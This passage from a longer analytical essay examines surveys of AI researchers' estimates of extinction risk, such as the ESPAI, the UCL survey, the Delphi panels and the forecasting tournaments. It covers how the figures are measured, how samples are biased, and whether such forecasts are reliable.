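The share of researchers who gave 10% or more is a better measure of the change. Portfolio reports 51% for 2024 across the three variants. The three shares from 2023, weighted by the number of people who answered each variant, average 47%. If AI Impacts assigned the variants in similar proportions both times, the share rose by about four percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in a hundred surveys, so the increase is probably real, but it makes a much less dramatic headline than "estimated risk doubles".

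Even that sentence is accurate only if the two samples are comparable, and a small change in who answered could account for the whole increase. Suppose worried researchers were no more likely than others to respond in 2023, but about a fifth more likely in 2024. The share giving 10% or more would then have risen from 47% to 51% even if no one had changed their mind.

Between 2022 and 2023, the median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. A reader who saw only the median would have concluded that nothing had changed. A fall this large in the share would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten thousand surveys. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but this is unlikely to have caused the fall, since researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

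The direct questions showed no comparable fall, so it is unclear whether researchers had become less worried. Still, answers to the older question changed far more in the year its median stayed the same than answers to the direct questions did in the year the general variant's median doubled. Anyone comparing rounds should check the shares and the mean before drawing a conclusion from the median.

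### Hopeful headlines from the same data

These surveys can also support an optimistic headline. In his criticism of the "half of AI researchers" claim, Sundin proposed a headline that twice as many AI researchers believe in a good outcome as in a bad one. He based it on the 2022 responses, in which 110 people gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance and 50 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance.

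Sundin's headline stretches the results in the same kind of way as the claims he was criticising. It presents a comparison between two extreme outcomes as one between good and bad, and it leaves out most of the sample, whose answers were below 50%. He meant it as a warning and wrote that nobody should draw such conclusions from this survey.

The means supported a hopeful headline more strongly in 2023 than in 2022. In 2022 the mean probability of an extremely good outcome was 1.7 times that of an extremely bad one (24% against 14%), and in 2023 it was about 2.6 times (23% against 9%). The median was 10% for the good outcome and 5% for the bad one in both years, so a writer using medians would have reported no change.

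In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About 33% of all respondents were in both groups, so optimists made up more than half of the 58%. One newspaper could report that "most AI researchers expect AI to do more good than harm" and another that "most AI researchers see a real chance of catastrophe", and they would largely be describing the same people.

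AI Impacts wrote in its summary of the 2023 results that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". No median or mean of the extinction answers can show this, because it depends on how each person answered about several outcomes. A single figure also can't show how much researchers agree. If nine people all say 15%, their mean is almost the same as in the invented example, where one person says 90% and two say zero. To distinguish these cases, a report has to give at least the quartiles, and preferably a chart of all the answers.

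### The forecast dates

Adamczewski's reanalysis is mainly about forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Analysts have even more choices to make when they combine these forecasts, including whether to use a median or a mean.

Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, 2045 and 2150 respectively. The median of their dates is 2045 and the mean is 2077. AI Impacts averages probabilities instead of dates, so its result also depends on how confident each person was and on the shape of the curve fitted to their answers.

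The headline also depends on which answers are included. When Grace announced the 2022 forecast of 37 years until HLMI, she said it came from a "complicated aggregate" and that she had "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation of labour. Those questions had produced much later dates in the 2016 survey, so including them would presumably have made the 2022 forecast later.

Writers who agree on a forecast can still describe its change in two ways. According to Portfolio, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years, from 45 in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The forecast date moved by 19 years, from 2061 to 2042. The other eight years are the time between the surveys, which would have shortened the wait even if no researcher had changed their forecast date.

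## What other surveys of experts found

If the ESPAI figures reflect what AI researchers think, other teams should get similar answers from other samples. This is hard to check, because almost nobody outside AI Impacts has asked the same kind of researcher the same question. Other teams have asked what worries researchers most, or how likely a much smaller disaster is. Those that asked about extinction mostly surveyed people who had come together because they were concerned about it.

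### What worries researchers most

The largest of these surveys seems at first to contradict the ESPAI. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, a public archive of preprints. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) reported the first findings, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account.

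The team gathered 165,226 names from papers submitted between January 2020 and February 2024 and emailed a random sample of 99,516. It sent two reminders and offered no payment. In total, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, about 50% more than AI Impacts received in 2023.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started their survey. Grace compares a lower figure of 4%, which counts only the responses they analysed, with the ESPAI's 15%, which counts anyone who answered at least one question. This comparison exaggerates the difference. The share of invited people who finished was 5.3% in the O'Donovan survey and about 13% in the 2023 ESPAI.

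Grace also noted that the London team had apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. According to the 2026 paper, the team kept only people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, which is an ordinary ethical rule. Her complaint about non-response bias is harder to answer, because the team doesn't describe comparing respondents with non-respondents and assumes some self-selection. A critic who dismisses the ESPAI because 85% of researchers ignored it can't consistently rely on a survey that about 95% of invitees didn't complete.

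The result that drew attention came from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Team members sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. They put only 3.4%, about 126 answers, in the existential risk category. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

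Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". She adds that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group (4.0% of answers) worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. Disempowerment came up in 1.0% of answers. Karanam did most of the sorting of answers into categories. One answer could fall into several categories, so at most 8.4% of respondents named any of these three concerns.

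Even 8.4% is far from the "half of AI researchers" claim, but the two figures measure different things. A person can think extinction possible and still worry more about something else. The London survey also gave respondents a list of ways AI could harm people's lives and let them tick as many as they liked. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, which only 8.8% had named as their one main worry in the open question. Similarly, 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent, while 4.0% wrote about privacy in the open question. The answers to the open question therefore don't show how many researchers consider something a risk.

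The 2024 ESPAI respondents, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10%, likewise worried more about AI-generated falsehoods than about an AI with the wrong goals. Conversely, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might still name it as their main worry, because so much is at stake.

A sceptic could still argue that if half of all researchers believed their 10% estimates, surely more than 3% of them would rank extinction as their top concern. A 10% chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to 800 million expected deaths, far more than fake news would cause.

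This assumes that people worry in proportion to expected harm, and they often don't. They worry about what they see in the news or at work, and about problems they might be able to do something about. Still, the objection has some force. So few people named extinction unprompted that the ESPAI percentages are hardly evidence of a profession preoccupied with it. The result also fits the suspicion that many ESPAI respondents made up a figure on the spot, but it doesn't show that the London respondents would have given a lower figure if asked for one.

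About half of the London respondents thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most intellectual work, was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought AGI was not inevitable.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and for asking questions that reveal little about how varied and uncertain their opinions are. The complaint about variety applies more to the headlines than to the survey, since AI Impacts also asks about everyday harms and has published the full spread of its 2023 answers. But an open question has the advantage of not suggesting extinction to the respondent. Its weakness is that someone has to interpret the answers afterwards. An answer about "misuse", for example, might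 refer to cheating in exams or to engineered viruses, and Karanam says few respondents gave details.

### A disaster as bad as nuclear war

Two years earlier, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed their own field, natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* asked whether it was "plausible" that the decisions of AI or machine-learning systems could lead, before the century ends, to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed.

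The 36% doesn't translate into a probability, because people use "plausible" differently. One researcher might call a 1% chance plausible while another would want 20%. Several respondents also said they would have agreed with a less extreme comparison than nuclear war. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, since people choose the training data and decide how to use the result. Someone with that view could expect a catastrophe and still disagree with the statement.

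Michael and colleagues infer that 36% understates how many researchers are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That is probably right for negative effects in general, but it doesn't show that more than 36% thought a disaster on this scale plausible. People would need to read the figure that way to use it alongside the ESPAI.

The ESPAI's 2022 round took place at about the same time, and 48% of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If everyone who gives a danger a 10% chance would also call it plausible, the language researchers were less worried than the ESPAI's respondents. Yet the statement put to the language researchers should have been easier to accept, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The statement's restriction to this century and to machines' "decisions" may explain part of the gap, and so may the difference between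 typing a number and agreeing with a sentence.

The sample is weaker than the ESPAI's. Michael and colleagues advertised their survey through a mailing list, at a conference, in chat groups and on Twitter, and sent personal invitations to 568 senior authors. The 327 responses they analysed came from about 5% of the 6,323 people who had published enough to qualify. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Americans made up 58% of the sample but 35% of the field's professional association, while researchers from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of the sample but 26% of the association. If Asian researchers in this field are more worried than others, as they were in the ESPAI, a geographically balanced sample would have produced more agreement.

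### A million deaths or $100 billion

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues), published in June 2026, produced figures that look much more alarming. In the study, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's figures and reasons. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

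The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, followed by 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

These percentages resemble the ESPAI's, but they refer to far smaller events. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths is about one in 8,000 people worldwide, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI-related harms already cost more than that each year.

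Human extinction would also count as catastrophic on this scale, but the study doesn't show how much of any estimate was for extinction. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates below 1% for the same period.

The figures for separate risks also invite a mistaken sum. If 18 independent dangers each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%:

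1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85

But the dangers overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could fall under both of the top two categories, so GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, warns against combining the figures.

The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) contains a different error. It said "One In Five" scientists thought AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The study's figure of 21.5% was an average probability, which would be the same if every expert had said 21.5%. Decrypt had made the same mistake with the ESPAI's 5% median two years earlier.

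The choice of experts probably raised the risk ratings. Participants needed two years' experience in a relevant role, such as AI governance or safety, or at least three research contributions on AI governance and risk. The 826 invitations that the team could track brought in 163 participants (20%). The other 109 came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that self-nominated experts may be more concerned than their peers, and that each person rated only the risks closest to their own work.

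One part of the study does help with interpreting the ESPAI, which doesn't specify whether people will take precautions. The Delphi experts gave estimates both with and without them. When they assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and their estimate for AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend fell from 17% to 9%. They gave both sets of figures in the same questionnaire, which may have encouraged them to make the two differ. Even so, an unstated assumption about precautions can nearly halve an estimate, so it matters more than most of the wording changes AI Impacts has tested.

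The study also supports the distinction between worry and expected harm. Every expert picked the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth in those picks, but twentieth when experts in each area rated severity.

### Changing the people

In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The summit is a small gathering for leaders in AI safety and other work on threats to humanity's survival. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%.

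The closest ESPAI question, which covered only the next 100 years, had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 14.4% in 2023. The lowest answer among the 59 leaders was also 5%, equal to the ESPAI median.

The summit's question differed in that it didn't name AI as the cause, and one respondent said that most of their probability came from events such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. But AI was the survey's main subject, and leaving out the cause can hardly explain a median five times as high. Nearly all the respondents had built careers around the danger, and the organisers noted that such a group is likely to lean towards concern. A critic added that the organisers had partly invited people who shared a particular outlook.

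Selection of this kind doesn't prove that the leaders are wrong. People may join the field because they are worried, or become worried because they have studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, which is consistent with both explanations.

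The Harvard event gives a little evidence on how hearing the arguments affects people. The audience had come to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present the case in his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about 180 people, 89 completed surveys both before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-authored, reports that the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

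So an hour of argument can raise estimates, at least among newcomers and at least immediately afterwards, but it can't explain why the audience's median was already about 50% when they arrived. Most of that must come from who attends such a talk. The answer bands may also have contributed. Five of the seven covered probabilities of 20% or more, and people who are unsure often pick something near the middle of a scale, which here was 40% to 60%. Only ten people in the audience described themselves as experts, so the result is almost no evidence of what experts think.

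Another question in the same survey shows the effect of the sample more clearly, because other pollsters had used identical wording. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed. So did 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinions may have shifted between the polls, but a range of more than 50 points on the same question shows how much the result depends on who is asked.

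### The press polls of autumn 2026

The cybersecurity news site Cybernews surveyed a group closer to the ESPAI's population. It questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, a few weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Romanian technology site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that all of them had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. Playtech doesn't say how many people Cybernews invited or how it found them.

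The French report *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, from Alliancy, found that more than four in ten of its 103 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. That is close to the ESPAI's 2023 results, in which between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the question. The French survey is the nearest thing to an independent check on the headline figure, but it is a weak one. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points, this sample may not have been random, and "catastrophe" could include events well short of extinction.

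Cybernews also asked about AI that improves itself with little human help. Playtech reports that 30.4% found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. As with the language researchers' answers, nobody can convert these into a probability, and a system could pose a "major risk" without causing a disaster.

Playtech announced that almost 40% of researchers in the poll wanted slower development of advanced systems, while Sandle wrote that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Both are accurate, because Sandle's figure includes a further 15.7% who wanted a temporary pause.

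The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled an even smaller group that autumn, 50 Nordic researchers. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a result of 50% would be compatible with anything from 36% to 64%. A regional poll also can't represent a field in which many researchers work in the United States and China.

In both the larger surveys and the Cybernews poll, more researchers worried about what people will do with AI than about losing control of it. Malicious use was the most common main worry in the London survey, and 37.9% of the Cybernews respondents named it as the chief danger of the next ten years. The Delphi experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks among their top concerns.

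### People or question

The table compares the surveys with the general variant of the ESPAI question. The last column gives the most likely reason for any difference in the results.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | 1,321 authors at six AI venues; 15% response to the whole survey | Probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | |
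| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI preprints; 4% to 8%, depending on the count | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk | Mainly the question |
| Michael and colleagues | 327 language-processing researchers; about 5% of those eligible | Whether an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible this century | 36% agreed | Both |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI risk; 20% of tracked invitations | Probability of over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar by 2030, for each of 24 risks | Mean of 10% or more for 18 risks | Both |
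| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | Mainly the people |
| Harvard event, 2026 | 89 of about 180 audience members | ESPAI question, assuming companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | Median 40% to 60%, mean 50.5% | Mainly the people |
| Cybernews, 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers; response rate not reported | Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe this century | Over 40% gave 10% or more | Little difference |

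Question format is most likely to explain the difference from AI Impacts' results in the London survey, because the same respondents gave very different answers about misinformation when the format changed. The summit's question was close to AI Impacts' own, so its difference is the one best explained by who was asked. The surveys of language researchers and the Delphi panel differed from AI Impacts' in both question and respondents, and the two effects can't be separated using the published results.

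A survey could test how much the ESPAI figures depend on the way AI Impacts raises the subject by asking a random sample of AI authors for their main worry first and their probability of extinction afterwards. If 3% named extinction and the median probability was still 5% or 10%, the London result and the ESPAI figures would both hold. If the median fell close to zero among people who had just written about misinformation or jobs, the ESPAI figures would depend much more on how the subject is raised.

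## Whether AI researchers can estimate this risk

A perfect survey would show what AI researchers believe, but not whether their beliefs are a good guide to the danger. Estimating the chance that AI will destroy or disempower humanity requires judging how companies, governments and armies will handle machines that nobody has built. Writing papers on machine learning gives little practice at that. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI. They still think that familiarity with the technology puts researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

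### The case for ignoring the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more critical in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They don't mind people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they object to governments using the forecasts, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation. They write that if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take the claim seriously without asking for evidence.

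A forecaster can sometimes supply that evidence by counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, and the estimate may vary by about 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar. No such records exist for human extinction caused by AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

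A forecaster can also calculate a risk from an accepted theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to extinction.

Without past cases or a theory to draw on, a forecaster can only point to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. They add that scoring rules barely penalise people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, a standard way to score forecasts, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably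 sure that the better forecaster had the better score.

That number makes the problem look worse than it is, because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would do. There is also a simpler test. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and the 1% is right, the chance that none of them happens is only about 5%:

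0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Scoring can therefore expose people who exaggerate small risks, provided there are enough rare events to score. But nobody has hundreds of events that resemble extinction by AI. The argument's strength comes mainly from this lack of comparable cases, not from the mathematics of scoring.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that surveying researchers and publishing the combined figures is "misinformative and should be ignored by policymakers". Combining guesses cancels errors in opposite directions but can't remove an error that everyone shares, and they suspect that AI researchers share one. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who believes that can reasonably fear the change might be terrible.

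The essay deliberately leaves out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger because, it argues, those who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof. That rule is defensible for making laws but one-sided for judging whether an estimate is too high. A researcher whose career depends on AI also has a motive to think it safe.

One reader commented on the essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase extinction risk, but it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the danger were negligible. The reader agreed, but asked that the policies also help if the danger is high.

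### Grace's defence

Grace calls the figures rough estimates and writes that urgent, dedicated study of the issues is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. She still thinks the survey is useful, because people have often said that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. If it were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured.

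This argument requires only that many respondents are not confident that AI will be safe, not that they are good forecasters. Non-response doesn't undermine it either, because about 1,560 published researchers in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and that is a large group whatever the people who didn't answer think.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to agreeing. If the estimates are used only to signal that some experts think the risk is significant, they write, "so be it". But they doubt that numbers are good even for this, because people interpret them so differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

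Grace also argues that policy depends on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states them. A government that chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it carefully is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. When no trustworthy model exists, she would often rather use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision.

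Grace is right that officials can't escape guessing by ignoring the survey, since a minister who does nothing is acting as if the risk were small. But some decisions need only a very rough guess. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%. People who put the risk at 0.4%, 3% and 10% should all support it. If a more expensive measure is worthwhile only above 2%, they will disagree, and someone has to decide whose estimate to use. Grace's argument doesn't settle that, because AI researchers may guess better than a minister but worse than trained forecasters.

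Most AI researchers may guess worse than the few who study this danger full time, but those specialists don't agree on a number either. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several of their estimates alongside Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

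Researchers who work on using AI to automate AI research are also divided. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 25 leading researchers from companies and universities disagreed about whether AI systems that build better AI systems would cause explosive growth in capabilities.

### What researchers know about the arguments

Many AI researchers know little of the literature on how AI might cause a catastrophe. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* measured their familiarity with it through a survey. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and about 10% responded. About two thirds of his 111 respondents were academics, and they included graduate students as well as published authors.

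Field asked respondents how well they knew four concepts from AI safety. The table shows how many had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
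| Instrumental convergence | the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue goals such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | the idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

The abstract says only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. The unfamiliar terms also weren't all about safety, since 43% didn't know empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. 51% of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so at least one in seven must have accepted something like the idea while being unfamiliar with the term.

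The link that Field found between unfamiliarity and lack of concern is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well. Of these, 15%, or three or four people, agreed that people can always just turn off badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

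AI safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or ten people at most, and most of them came from a fellowship programme in which Field took part. They strongly rejected the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, while the academics averaged 3.27. They also knew the safety concepts much better than the other respondents. A few people who differ this much on both measures could produce much of such a weak correlation.

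Field suggests that sceptics' doubts may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. People may also read the research because they are already worried. People who take the danger seriously invented most of the research's technical terms, so knowing them is partly a sign that someone found the subject worth studying. Similarly, someone who knows the technical terms of astrology is probably more likely than average to believe in it.

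Field also ran an experiment that could have supported his explanation. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about powerful technologies, and one was a news article that didn't mention extinction. He found no statistically significant difference in how the readings changed people's opinions. However, only 87 people got past this stage, and one short reading can't make up for not knowing a whole subject.

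About 77% of his respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since the danger could be smaller than campaigners claim and still deserve attention.

The ESPAI respondents who had barely considered the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This helps Grace answer the charge of self-selection, but it makes the figure look less like expert judgement, because their 5% can't have come from careful analysis. The college graduates in the experiment by Karger and colleagues also gave a median of 5% when they answered a similar question with a percentage. Perhaps 5% is what educated people say when they think something is unlikely but can't rule it out.

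People who build AI systems may know things that are relevant to the danger, even if they have never thought about extinction. But one would then expect their answers to differ from those of people without that knowledge, and the medians don't. The respondents who had thought a lot about the subject had a higher median and are the survey's best candidates for expert judgement, but they are also the people most likely to have been worried before they took it.

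### Forecasts of AI progress

The ESPAI also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, which researchers ought to be better at predicting than extinction. AI Impacts doesn't appear to have published a full scorecard, but AI has already done some of the tasks earlier than forecast. In 2016, respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but chatbots were doing so by early 2023.

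The 2023 respondents were probably even more wrong about mathematics. Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing unsolved problem, which puts the mathematics in the 2040s at the earliest. But on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published "Sharing AI progress in mathematics", an announcement with an accompanying collection of manuscripts, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites. If even a few of the manuscripts contain publishable theorems that AI proved, the respondents' estimate was much too late.

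The forecasts have moved in both directions. Respondents in the later rounds gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey. This could mean that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic, but some of the change was unavoidable. AI Impacts kept asking about every task, including any that AI might already have mastered, and a forecast can't be earlier than the survey itself. If the 2016 respondents predicted 2020 for a task and were right, the 2022 and 2023 forecasts would still have to be later than 2020.

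From 2022 to 2023, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so respondents had good reason to change their minds. But if a year of news can move a forecast by 13 years, the earlier forecast was much less certain than a single date suggests.

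A newer panel has made the same kind of error. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have a track record of unusually accurate predictions. In late 2025 it asked how well the best AI system would do on a set of very hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Institute concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

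A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. This is a good reason not to read too much into one test, but the experts had still expected that reaching that score would take five years.

Experts also disagree about clearly defined events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30%. These estimates can't all be close to the truth, and everyone will eventually know whether AI has solved one.

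### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether experts and skilled forecasters would agree if they had time to argue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that 169 participants, both superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity, explained their forecasts and tried to change each other's minds from June to October 2022.

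Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, a much wider gap than the one between the two medians. Only about a quarter of superforecasters gave 1% or more.

Months of debate changed few minds, according to the tournament's own report, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this shows there is too little evidence to persuade anyone. They add that anyone who must use one of the two estimates should use the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have outperformed subject experts in earlier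 research.

A later check makes that advice harder to defend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled, four of which were about AI benchmarks. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
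|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. But all four results reflect rapid progress in language models, so the experts may have made one correct judgment rather than four. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

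The check gives some support to both sides of the argument about surveys. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which supports Grace's side. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that current trends would continue. The medians seemed slightly better than the no-change rule but didn't beat trend extrapolation, which can't be applied to extinction because there is no past trend. On the AI questions, both groups erred in the same direction, and taking a median can't remove a shared error.

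The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust, but it found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their level of concern about existential risk. More questions will be settled in 2030. Until then, the tournament gives little reason to prefer either the 3% or the 0.38% estimate.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

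Experts who underestimate how fast AI will improve may also be underestimating the danger, but only part of their estimate depends on the speed of progress. If we ignore disasters caused by weaker systems, the chance of catastrophe by a given date is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI by then) × P(catastrophe if powerful AI exists)

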